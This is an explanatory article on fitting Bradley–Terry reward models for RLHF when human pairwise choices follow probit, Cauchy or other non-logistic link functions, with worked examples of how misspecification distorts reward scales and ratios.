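# Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model when human choices follow a different link function

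## Pairwise choices, link functions and the Bradley–Terry fit

A reward model gives numerical scores to a language model's answers, with higher scores for answers that people prefer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

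To turn choices into scores, a developer has to assume how the chance of picking an answer depends on how much better it is than the alternative. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which that chance is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between the two answers' scores. If people's choices follow a different curve, the fitting procedure still returns scores, but it is an open question what those scores measure.

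### From two answers to a probability

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

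Suppose that each answer has a utility, meaning its true value to the person choosing: u_A for GPT-4's answer and u_B for the other. People don't always pick the answer with the higher utility, because their judgment varies. On a worse day, someone might skim the longer answer and pick the short one. The standard way to allow for this is to add a random noise term ε to each utility and assume that the person picks A whenever u_A + ε_A is greater than u_B + ε_B.

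The idea goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone considered how people compare weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting. In his account, the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next, and a person prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment.

Rearranging the inequality, A wins when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than u_A − u_B. So

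P(A preferred to B) = G(u_A − u_B),

where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two noise terms. G is the link function, or link: the increasing curve that turns a utility difference into a choice probability. (Statistics texts often give the name to the inverse of this curve.) If both noise terms come independently from one distribution with cumulative function F and density f, then

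G(t) = ∫ F(x + t) f(x) dx.

When ε_A equals x, answer A wins if ε_B falls below x + t, which has probability F(x + t). The integral averages this probability over all values of x. Because the two noise terms are interchangeable, G(0) = 1/2 and G(−t) = 1 − G(t), even if F is not symmetric. Links without this symmetry, called asymmetric links, can arise when judges favour whichever answer they read first.

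In RLHF the comparisons come from many people, so ε includes disagreement between them as well as each person's own inconsistency. Thurstone noted that going from one judge to a group requires an extra assumption, which he considered safe as long as the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the items being compared.

### Normal, Gumbel and Cauchy noise

Thurstone assumed that the noise was normal. In the simplest version of his model, Case V, every item has independent noise with the same standard deviation s. The difference between two noise terms is then also normal, with standard deviation s√2, which gives the probit link G(t) = Φ(t/(s√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative curve. Thurstone used this link in reverse, to turn choice percentages into distances. If people prefer one specimen to another 75% of the time, the normal table gives 0.674,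 and multiplying by 1.414 puts the two specimens 0.95 noise standard deviations apart. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that if the normal noise terms share a common correlation instead of being independent, only the unit of the scale changes.

The logistic curve comes from Gumbel noise. The Gumbel distribution, F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), describes the largest of a great many independent draws, and it leans to the right. Put it into the integral above and substitute y = e^(−x):

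G(t) = ∫ exp(−y e^(−t)) exp(−y) dy, for y from 0 to infinity, = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the logistic function, usually written σ(t). If we define each item's "strength" v as the exponential of its utility, the formula becomes v_A/(v_A + v_B). Ernst Zermelo published that form in 1928 in a study of chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. In the logistic case, the utility difference is the logarithm of the odds.

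Cauchy noise is also bell-shaped, but its tails are so thick that it has no finite variance. The difference of two standard Cauchy terms is a Cauchy term with twice the spread, which gives G(t) = 1/2 + arctan(t/2)/π. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, lists this arctan model with probit and logit as a common model for binary choices, and traces it to work from 1910. This heavy-tailed link approaches certainty more slowly than the logistic curve, so it might suit judges who occasionally misread an answer completely.

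The table uses a common scale to make the curves easier to compare. One unit is the utility difference at which people pick the better item 75% of the time.

| Utility difference | Probit | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 96.4% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 92.2% |

The probit and logistic links give choice probabilities within about 1.5 percentage points of each other. Yellott recalls that Luce's 1959 book had a table showing how close the two are, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the fitted models are usually very similar. The relative gap is larger in the far tail. At a difference of 4, the worse item wins about 0.3% of the time under the probit link, 1.2% under the logistic and 7.8% under the Cauchy.

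The second row of the table also shows that a link is an assumption about how pairwise probabilities combine. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two utility differences add up to 2, so A should beat C 90% of the time under a logistic link and 85% under a Cauchy link. For any link G, the probability that A beats C is G applied to the sum of G⁻¹(p_AB) and G⁻¹(p_BC). Yellott showed that this rule captures everything a link implies about pairs, and that two links allow exactly the same sets of pairwise probabilities only if rescaling the utility axis turns one into the other. Every link fits a single pair, because there are no other comparisons to combine it with.

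The underlying noise is harder to identify than the link. Yellott points to distributions quite unlike the Gumbel whose differences are exactly logistic, so perfectly logistic pairwise choices would not establish that the noise is Gumbel. The normal case is an exception, since by a theorem of Harald Cramér only normal noise gives a normal difference.

### What pairwise choices leave open

The choice probability depends only on differences between utilities, so adding the same number to every utility does not change it. As Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Analysts resolve this by convention, either setting one item's score to zero or making the scores sum to zero.

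Cattelan adds that two studies can share a scale only if at least one item appears in both. This matters for reward models because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the answers to another, does not change the probability of any observed choice. A neural network computes all the scores with the same weights, so in practice it will give each prompt some offset, but the comparisons do not determine that offset. If an answer about South Africa scores higher than one about cooking, the difference does not reflect any judgement about which is better.

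The unit of utility is also arbitrary, since doubling every utility and the noise leaves each choice unchanged. The choices reveal only the size of a utility difference relative to the spread of the noise, so choosing a particular G sets the spread and with it the unit. Thurstone made this choice deliberately in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, proposing the standard deviation of the noise as the natural unit for psychological scales. It would replace the "just noticeable difference" of older psychology, which he regarded as a measure of the physical stimulus. Under the Bradley–Terry convention, one more unit of utility multiplies the odds of being chosen by e, about 2.72, and the underlying Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28.

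The size of a fitted gap depends on the choice of unit and scale, as an example from Cattelan shows. Students in Vienna compared pairs of foreign universities where they might spend a semester; 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris, and 26 had no preference. A probit fit to the data on six universities puts London 0.42 standard deviations of the noise difference above Paris, which corresponds to a 66% chance of choosing London. The same gap is 0.60 in Thurstone's unit and about 0.68 on the logistic scale.

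So the size of a reward difference depends on the judges as well as the answers. If the scale of the noise in judges' choices doubled while their tastes stayed the same, a logistic fit to logistic choices would return differences half as large. The ratio of two differences does not depend on this scale, so ratios are the natural quantity to check when the link is wrong.

### The reward-model loss

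Developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model, removing its output layer and putting in a layer that returns one number r for a prompt and an answer. For each comparison in the data the training loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Liu and colleagues (2026) present this in their survey as the standard way to derive rewards from preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF reward models as Bradley–Terry models whose scores come from features of the items.

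The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices under the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, a judge picks answer i over answer j with probability σ(r_i − r_j), and picks j over i with probability 1 − σ(r_i − r_j) = σ(r_j − r_i). Either way, the observed choice has probability σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). For independent comparisons these probabilities multiply, and taking the negative logarithm turns their product into a sum to minimise. The scores with the lowest total loss are therefore the maximum-likelihood scores under Bradley–Terry, and "logistic fit" is a convenient name for them whatever link the judges actually follow. Under an assumption of normal noise, Φ would replace σ and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

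When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Each comparison pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is the probability that the current scores gave to the opposite choice. An upset therefore moves the scores much more than an expected result does.

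At the minimum these pushes cancel. If every item has a free score of its own, this happens when each item's actual number of wins equals the number that the fitted probabilities predict for it:

wins of i = Σ_j m_ij σ(r_i − r_j),

where m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion. It is a property of the fitting procedure and holds for any set of choices to which finite scores can be fitted, including choices that no logistic curve produced. When the true link is something else, the fit still gets every item's total right, and the errors turn up in how the wins divide among its opponents. With more and more data the scores settle on fixed values, the limiting scores, and these need not be the utilities.

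### Why the logistic curve

Ian Hamilton recalls that a woman at a sports statistics conference asked him why he would choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone's model. He replied vaguely that it was analytically nice and simple, and she looked unconvinced. The paper he later wrote with Tawn and Firth collects some two dozen ways of arriving at the model. These differ greatly in kind, and it is worth asking how each relates to human judges.

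Much of the logistic link's appeal is computational. Its log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so it has no local maxima that are not global. McFadden attributes the availability of efficient programs by 1976 to this property. He also notes that, among the usual models, only the logistic one has an explicit formula for choices between many options. With normal noise, the calculation was easy for three options, demanding for four or five, and infeasible beyond that. For pairs, the logistic model has only a slight advantage over probit, because the probit likelihood is also concave and a modern computer evaluates Φ about as easily as σ. The Cauchy likelihood is not concave. A reward model's logistic log-likelihood is concave in the scores but not in the weights of the network that computes them, so training has no guarantee against getting stuck at a local maximum.

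A related attraction is that the logistic fit needs only each item's total number of wins and the record of which pairs met. Beating a strong opponent and losing to a weak one counts the same as the reverse. Hamilton and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry is the only model with this property. They also state that, of all sets of probabilities that reproduce the win totals, the Bradley–Terry set has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions. A league may well want its table to depend only on wins, but this preference about scoring rules does not mean that judges comparing chatbot answers choose as Bradley–Terry assumes.

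Luce's axiom, which is closer to a statement about behaviour, says that the chance of choosing an option from a small set equals its chance in the full set divided by the combined chance, also in the full set, of all the small set's options. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on what else is on offer, and the chance of choosing A over B is v_A/(v_A + v_B). Yellott found a weaker condition that gives the same result within Thurstone's framework. Suppose someone is offered one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. With independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this.

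Luce's axiom is less plausible when only some of the options are duplicated. If a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus, and an otherwise identical blue bus is added, the axiom gives each option a one-in-three chance, although the traveller presumably still takes the car half the time. Fang and colleagues mention this example among the standard criticisms, and say that people often use the axiom because it is mathematically tractable. The criticism mostly concerns sets of three or more options. For pairs, the axiom reduces to the rule that odds multiply along a chain, so if A is chosen over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, A must be chosen over C at 9 to 1. The coffee example, though plausible, does not establish whether people choose that way.

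Gumbel noise also has a possible psychological explanation. If an impression is made up of many small stimuli and the strongest one determines it, the noise is Gumbel under fairly general conditions. Hamilton and colleagues, who credit this argument to a 1967 paper, also note that the noise is normal if the impression is the average of the stimuli. Nobody knows which of these, if either, better describes a person reading two chatbot answers.

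None of these arguments rests on observations of people choosing. Thurstone's own model had the same gap. He defined the scale so that the noise on it would be normal, admitted that he lacked proof, and suggested trying triangular and other distributions. He thought the data agreed well with the normal curve, but the table above shows why such agreement would be little evidence against the logistic one. The convenience of a formula doesn't establish whether choice data can distinguish the candidates at all.

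### Order, ratios and probabilities

How much a wrong link matters depends on what the scores are used for. If three answers to one prompt have utilities 0, 1 and 3, picking the best answer only requires scores in the right order. Training a language model usually also requires the right ratios between score differences, because it involves trading off a gain on one answer against a loss on another. In this example, the difference between the best and middle answers should be twice the difference between the middle and worst. Predicting how often people will prefer one answer to another requires correct choice probabilities. If the true link is logistic, these are 73% for the middle answer over the worst, 88% for the best over the middle, and 95% for the best over the worst.

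A fit can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Scores of 0, 2 and 6 would keep the order and the ratios, but applying σ to the lower gap would give 88% instead of the true 73%. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would keep the order and give the right probability for the lower pair, but would shrink the upper gap to the size of the lower one.

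## What the logistic fit converges to when the link is wrong

When judges follow a link G, they pick item i over item j with probability P_ij = G(u_i − u_j). With unlimited data, a logistic fit converges to limiting scores that depend on these probabilities and on w_ij, the share of all comparisons that are between i and j.

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether a maximum-likelihood estimate still converges, and whether its limit means anything, when no setting of the model's parameters matches the process behind the data. Huber had already given general conditions under which it converges. White emphasised an interpretation from information theory, in which the estimate converges to the version of the model closest to the truth, in a precise sense that follows directly from the reward-model loss.

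### The closest logistic probabilities

Take a single pair. Let P be the true probability that judges pick the first item, and Q = σ(r_i − r_j) the probability that the fitted scores imply. A fraction P of the comparisons each add −log Q to the loss, and the others each add −log(1 − Q), so with unlimited data the average loss is

−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q).

Even a perfect prediction, Q = P, leaves some loss, because the judges are inconsistent. Subtracting that unavoidable part leaves

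D(P‖Q) = P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the fitted ones. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when P and Q are swapped. If judges prefer an answer 90% of the time and the scores imply 99%, the divergence is 0.144. If judges prefer it 99% of the time and the scores imply 90%, the divergence is 0.071. In this example, the divergence is about twice as large when the scores are overconfident as when they are underconfident.

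The unavoidable part of the loss does not depend on the scores. The limiting scores are therefore the ones that minimise the average divergence over all pairs,

Σ w_ij D(P_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)).

The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the same argument for models in general and call the result the "KL-projection" of the truth onto the model. If the true link is logistic, setting the scores equal to the utilities makes every term zero. For any other link, some terms will usually stay positive, and the fit has to balance errors on one pair against errors on another.

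Some practitioners define their scores this way from the start. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) rank language models using website visitors' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. They use the Bradley–Terry scores that minimise the expected loss, and acknowledge that the true win rates may not follow the logistic formula. Such scores exist even if voters don't choose as Bradley and Terry assumed, but their existence doesn't show how they relate to the voters' utilities.

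### The score equation

Recall that a win over j pushes r_i up in proportion to 1 − σ(r_i − r_j), and a loss pushes it down in proportion to σ(r_i − r_j). With unlimited data, the average push is

P_ij [1 − σ(r_i − r_j)] − (1 − P_ij) σ(r_i − r_j) = P_ij − σ(r_i − r_j).

At the minimum the pushes from all opponents cancel, so each item i must satisfy

Σ_j w_ij [P_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)] = 0.

Statisticians call this the score equation, where "score" means the slope of a log-likelihood, not an item's rating. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) derives it for players in a game, with w_ij as the probability that the matchmaking system pairs i with j. The equation is the unlimited-data version of the previous section's rule about win totals, and it means that the fit reproduces each item's expected number of wins.

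The equation does not always have a finite solution. An item that wins every comparison has no best score, because raising its score always lowers the loss. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite scores exist, and are unique once the analyst fixes the zero point, if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Butler and Whelan point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that when the condition fails, some fitted probabilities can reach 0 or 1.

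Reward-model data can easily fail Ford's condition. If a prompt has two answers and one person votes once, the losing answer has no wins. If each answer had its own free score, training would push the two scores apart without limit. In practice, the network computes all scores from shared weights and developers stop training after a limited time, which usually keeps the rewards finite.

With unlimited data the condition is much milder. It holds if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through chains of other items, and every P_ij lies strictly between 0 and 1. The probit, logistic and Cauchy links always satisfy the second requirement. A link derived from bounded noise might not, since an item far enough ahead of the rest would never lose.

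If the comparisons link all the items, the logistic log-likelihood is strictly concave once the arbitrary zero point is fixed, so its maximizer is unique. Jeon and Kim (2013), in *Revisiting the Bradley-Terry model and its application to information retrieval*, use the same kind of argument to show that a pairwise fit with the correct link recovers the true utilities, provided that the logarithm of the link is strictly concave. With the wrong link, the maximizer is still unique, but it need not match the true utilities.

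### Why two items fit and three do not

With only two items, the score equation says that σ(r_i − r_j) = P_ij. Solving for the score difference gives

r_i − r_j = h(u_i − u_j), where h(t) = log[G(t)/(1 − G(t))].

The function h is the log-odds curve of the link. It converts a true utility difference t into the score difference that a logistic fit assigns to a pair when fitted to that pair alone. The fitted probability for that pair is exactly right, even if h(t) is quite different from t.

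Add a third item, and let A, B and C run from best to worst. Write a for the utility difference between A and B, and b for the difference between B and C. To get all three probabilities right, the fit would need score differences of h(a) between A and B, h(b) between B and C, and h(a + b) between A and C. But scores add along a chain: the difference between A and C is always the sum of the two shorter ones. An exact fit therefore requires

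h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b).

If this holds for all a and b, it is Cauchy's functional equation, and an increasing curve satisfies it only if it is a straight line through zero. Applying the rule repeatedly gives h(2) = 2h(1) and h(1/2) = h(1)/2, and in the same way h(1) determines h at every fraction. Because h is increasing, those values determine it everywhere else. So h(t) = ct for some positive constant c, and G(t) = σ(ct), which is the logistic link with a different unit of utility. Under any other link, some sets of three items have choice probabilities that no Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly.

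Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 free scores. For ten answers, that is 45 probabilities and 9 scores. A probit model also has 9 free scores, so it is no more flexible than Bradley–Terry, but it turns those scores into a different set of 45 probabilities.

The data can reveal a wrong link only if the comparisons form a closed loop. If judges compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the fit can match both observed probabilities exactly. The error then appears only in the probability the scores imply for choosing A over C.

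### A probit example

Suppose that A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and that the judges follow the probit link G(t) = Φ(t), so that one unit of utility is one standard deviation of the noise difference. They prefer A to B and B to C 84.1% of the time each, and A to C 97.7% of the time. The log-odds are 1.67 for each of the first two pairs and 3.76 for A over C. A Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds for A over C to equal the sum of the other two, which is only 3.34, so it cannot match all three probabilities.

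If judges compare every pair equally often, a design known as balanced comparisons, the two short steps get the same score difference x by symmetry. The score equation for A is then

σ(x) + σ(2x) = 0.841 + 0.977,

which gives x = 1.73. The scores are 0, 1.73 and 3.46. They imply that A beats B 84.9% of the time, about 0.8 percentage points too often, and that A beats C 96.9% of the time, about 0.8 points too seldom. The errors cancel in A's total, as they must.

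Changing how often each pair comes up changes the scores, although the judges and the items stay the same:

| Comparisons | B minus C | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C equally, never A–C | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| All pairs equally | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| A–C three times as often as each other pair | 1.78 | 1.78 | 3.56 |
| B–C and A–C, never A–B | 1.67 | 2.09 | 3.76 |
| A–B and A–C, never B–C | 2.09 | 1.67 | 3.76 |

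The errors in the last two rows are the most harmful to a reward model. The utilities are evenly spaced, but the fit makes one short step 25% larger than the other, and which step is larger depends only on which pair the judges skipped. A developer looking at the scores alone might conclude that the improvement from B to A was worth more than the one from C to B, or the reverse.

In the balanced case, the fitted log-odds are off by 0.06 for each short step and by 0.30 for the long one. When errors are small, the divergence for a pair is roughly half the squared error in log-odds, multiplied by P(1 − P). The factor P(1 − P) is 0.133 for the short steps and 0.022 for the long one, so the same log-odds error adds about six times as much divergence on a short step. Near certainty, even a sizeable change in the score difference barely changes the predicted probability, so errors there add little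 to the divergence.

A different measure of closeness would give different scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) fits additive scores to the log-odds of every pair by least squares, weighting all pairs equally. On the probit example, this gives steps of 1.81 and a total of 3.62. Both methods would recover the true utilities under a logistic link, but under the probit link neither result is more correct than the other as the Bradley–Terry scores of these three items.

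The statistician Andreas Buja makes the same point about linear regression. If the true relationship is curved, the slope of the best straight line depends on where the data lie along the curve. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the choice of pairs determines where the data lie. A developer who draws both answers from one language model will tend to get many close pairs and few lopsided ones, while one who mixes strong and weak models will get more lopsided pairs. Even with the same judges, the two datasets can lead to different reward scales.

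This affects Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows voters more pairs of similarly good models because those outcomes are less certain. Chiang and colleagues correct for it by dividing each vote's loss by the probability of choosing that pair, so that the scores approach those from balanced comparisons even if the sampling rule changes. The corrected scores are still a compromise. In the probit example, the correction would move them from another row of the table to the balanced row. Without such a correction, uneven pairing can change the ranking as well as stretch the scale, and Tang and colleagues construct a five-player case in which it puts two players in the wrong order.

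### What robust standard errors measure

Analysts who suspect that their model is wrong often report robust standard errors, also known as sandwich or Huber–White standard errors. The usual formula relies on a property of correct models: the variance of the log-likelihood's slope, from one observation to the next, equals its average curvature. Under a wrong model the two generally differ. The Stanford notes derive the replacement for a single parameter. With n observations, the variance of the estimate is approximately

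(variance of the slope) / [n × (average curvature)²].

With several parameters, the variance term sits between two copies of the inverse curvature, which is why the formula is called a "sandwich". It describes how far an estimate is likely to fall from its limit. For a logistic fit, a robust interval for a reward difference is therefore an interval for the difference between the limiting scores. Chatbot Arena uses sandwich intervals this way.

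In the probit example, such an interval can miss the judges' actual choice probability. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the fitted difference between A and C has a robust standard error of about 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.39 to 3.52, or 96.8% to 97.1% as a probability. The judges actually choose A over C 97.7% of the time, a log-odds of 3.76, which is more than nine standard errors from the centre of the interval. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 3.46.

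King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, argue that when robust and ordinary standard errors diverge, it is very optimistic to assume that the model's other estimates are sound. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, sees little justification for robust standard errors in choice models, because the estimates from a wrong model usually converge to the wrong values. A large divergence is still a useful warning, though close agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right. In the probit example, the ordinary standard error is 0.033, almost the same as the robust one, so comparing the two would not reveal that the link was wrong.

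## How light and heavy tails distort reward differences

A wrong link can cause a pure scale error, where every reward difference is the same multiple of the true utility difference. It can also cause a shape error, where the multiple varies from pair to pair, so the ratios between differences are wrong too.

Scale error is often harmless. If a developer trains a language model to earn high rewards but fixes in advance how far it may drift from its starting point, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the result, as Kallus (2025) notes in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. Shape error is a more serious problem because rescaling the rewards can't correct it.

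In the previous section's balanced probit example, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 became scores of 0, 1.73 and 3.46. These scores were wrong only in scale because the items were evenly spaced, and real answers rarely have evenly spaced utilities.

### Matching probit and logistic units

Psychometricians have long converted between the probit and logistic scales. Item response theory models the chance that a person answers a test question correctly, and psychometricians often replace its normal curve with the simpler logistic one. The conversion requires a constant c that makes σ(ct) resemble Φ(t), where t is measured in standard deviations of the noise difference, and three values of c are common.

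The first, about 1.6, gives the curves the same slope at zero. The slope of Φ(t) there is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and the slope of σ(ct) is c/4, so c must be 1.596. The second, 1.702, minimizes the largest vertical gap between the curves. *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* (Camilli, 1994) traces it to a 1952 derivation by Haley. The third, 1.814, is π/√3, the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, and gives the two distributions the same variance.

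The constants differ because matching slopes uses only the middle of the curve, while matching variances depends heavily on the tails, where the logistic distribution is thicker. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, puts the ratio of logistic to normal units at about 1.6 near a probability of 50%, 1.65 at 80%, 1.70 at 88% and 1.80 at 96%. He concludes that 1.7 is too high for tests with an average success rate below 85%.

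A logistic fit to probit choices finds its own compromise among these ratios, such as the 1.73 of the balanced example.

### Why close probabilities can give distant scores

The curves Φ(t) and σ(1.7t) differ by less than 0.01 everywhere. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter on the statistics of ability tests, cites this result and adds that, for simple descriptive purposes, a graph of one curve would serve equally well for the other. But this closeness in probability does not extend to reward differences, because they are on the log-odds scale. The table compares Φ(t) with σ(1.702t).

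| Utility difference | Probit | Rescaled logistic | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.15% | 70.08% | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 97.72% | 96.78% | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.40% | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.89% | 0.11 | 3.55 |

As the utility difference grows from 2 to 4, the gap between the two link functions shrinks to about a ninth when measured in probability but grows tenfold when measured in log-odds. A small change in a probability P changes the log-odds by about that amount divided by P(1 − P). An increase of one tenth of a percentage point raises the log-odds by 0.004 when P is 50% and by about 0.1 when P is 99%.

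When the better item is almost certain to win, its log-odds of winning are almost exactly minus the logarithm of the chance of an upset. Two such log-odds therefore differ by roughly the logarithm of the ratio of their upset chances. At a utility difference of 3, the worse item wins 0.13% of the time under the probit link and 0.60% under the rescaled logistic. The second chance is 4.5 times the first, so the log-odds are about 1.50 (the natural logarithm of 4.5) higher under the probit link.

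Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raise a related concern in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Training a language model with log-odds as the reward means that a small increase in a preference probability already close to 1 is rewarded as much as a larger increase near 50%. For example, raising a probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to 99.33%.

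### How the log-odds curve grows

The log-odds curve h gives the score difference that a logistic model assigns to a pair when fitted to that pair alone. If utility is measured in units of the noise difference's scale parameter, the Cauchy link is G(t) = 1/2 + arctan(t)/π.

| Utility difference t | Probit h(t) | Probit h(t)/t | Cauchy h(t) | Cauchy h(t)/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
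| 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 6.61 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 0.72 |

The error is not only one of scale, because h(t)/t varies with |t|. Under the probit link the ratio rises, so the fit stretches large differences more than small ones. Under the Cauchy link it falls, so the fit compresses large differences relative to small ones.

The tails explain both patterns. For the probit link, the chance of an upset is the area under the normal density φ beyond t. At a distance v past t, the density is φ(t) exp(−tv − v²/2). When t is large, nearly all the area lies at small v, where the v² term is negligible, so the area is close to φ(t)/t. Taking minus the logarithm gives

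h(t) ≈ t²/2 + log t + 0.92.

This gives 6.52 at t = 3, where the exact value is 6.61. The first term dominates as t grows, so doubling a very large utility difference roughly quadruples the score difference.

For the Cauchy link, the chance of an upset is arctan(1/t)/π, which is close to 1/(πt) for large t. Hence

h(t) ≈ log(πt).

Under the Cauchy link, doubling a large utility difference adds only about log 2, or 0.69, to the score difference. When the utility difference t is large, increasing it by one unit adds about t to the score difference under the probit link and about 1/t under the Cauchy link.

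Some links, such as the linear link, have even lighter tails than the probit. The linear link rises in a straight line until it reaches certainty, so h becomes infinite at a finite utility difference. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) simulated judges with a linear link, and most of the algorithms that assumed a logistic link performed significantly worse.

### Three unevenly spaced answers

Suppose that answers C, B and A have utilities 0, 0.5 and 3. The upper gap, from B to A, is 2.5, five times the lower gap from C to B. Judges compare every pair equally often. Write x for the fitted lower gap and y for the fitted upper gap. The score equation for A requires its fitted and true win rates to have the same total, and the one for C does the same for its losses:

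σ(y) + σ(x + y) = P_AB + P_AC

σ(x) + σ(x + y) = P_BC + P_AC.

Together these mean that the fitted probabilities for the two shorter gaps are both off by the same amount e, and that the probability for A over C is off by −e. Since the score differences add up, e must satisfy

L(P_BC + e) + L(P_AB + e) = L(P_AC − e),

where L(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. This leaves one equation with one unknown.

Under the probit link, the true probabilities are 69.15% for B over C, 99.38% for A over B and 99.87% for A over C. With e = 0, the left side is 0.81 + 5.08 ≈ 5.88 and the right side is 6.61. Raising e to 0.00098 makes both sides equal 6.06. This gives x = 0.81 and y = 5.25, so the limiting scores are about 0 for C, 0.81 for B and 6.06 for A. The upper gap is about 6.5 times the lower one, instead of 5 times.

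Under the Cauchy link, the true probabilities are 64.8%, 87.9% and 89.8%. With e = 0, the left side is 0.61 + 1.98 = 2.59, now larger than the right side, 2.17. The solution is e = −0.0168, with x = 0.54 and y = 1.83. The limiting scores are about 0, 0.54 and 2.37, and the ratio y/x is 3.4.

Rescaling the scores to restore the lower gap to 0.5 would give A a score of 3.73 under the probit link and 2.21 under the Cauchy link, compared with its true utility of 3.

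Under the probit link, the error is hard to detect by checking the reward model's predictions. Every fitted probability is within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, but the fitted ratio of reward differences is almost 30% too high. In 10,000 comparisons of A with C, judges would choose C about 13 times, while the fit would predict about 23. The error is easier to detect under the Cauchy link, where each prediction is off by 1.7 percentage points.

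The direction of the distortion also depends on which pairs the judges compare. This table gives the fitted ratio of the upper gap to the lower gap when the judges skip one pair and compare the others equally often.

| Comparisons | Probit ratio | Cauchy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Never A–C | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Never A–B | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Never B–C | 3.3 | 10.5 |

The distortion reverses in the last row, where the judges never compare the two close answers, B and C, directly. The fitted gap between B and C therefore comes from subtracting one large score difference from another. Under the probit link, h is steep at large differences, so the subtraction exaggerates the gap. Under the Cauchy link, h is nearly flat there, so the gap almost disappears. Light tails therefore do not always exaggerate the value of an outstanding answer.

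### Random answers as a link

Judges sometimes choose without regard to quality, because they click the wrong button or lose concentration. Suppose that a fraction ε of choices are coin flips and the rest follow a logistic link. The overall link is

G(t) = (1 − ε)σ(t) + ε/2.

If a fraction ε of choices are random, the better answer never wins more than 1 − ε/2 of the time, so the log-odds of a pair never exceed log[(2 − ε)/ε]. When ε is 10%, the better answer wins at most 95% of the time, and the log-odds never exceed log 19 = 2.94. Utility differences of 1, 2, 3 and 5 then give log-odds of 0.89, 1.68, 2.28 and 2.82. For close pairs, the effect is roughly a 10% reduction in scale, but a difference of 10 is almost indistinguishable from one of 5.

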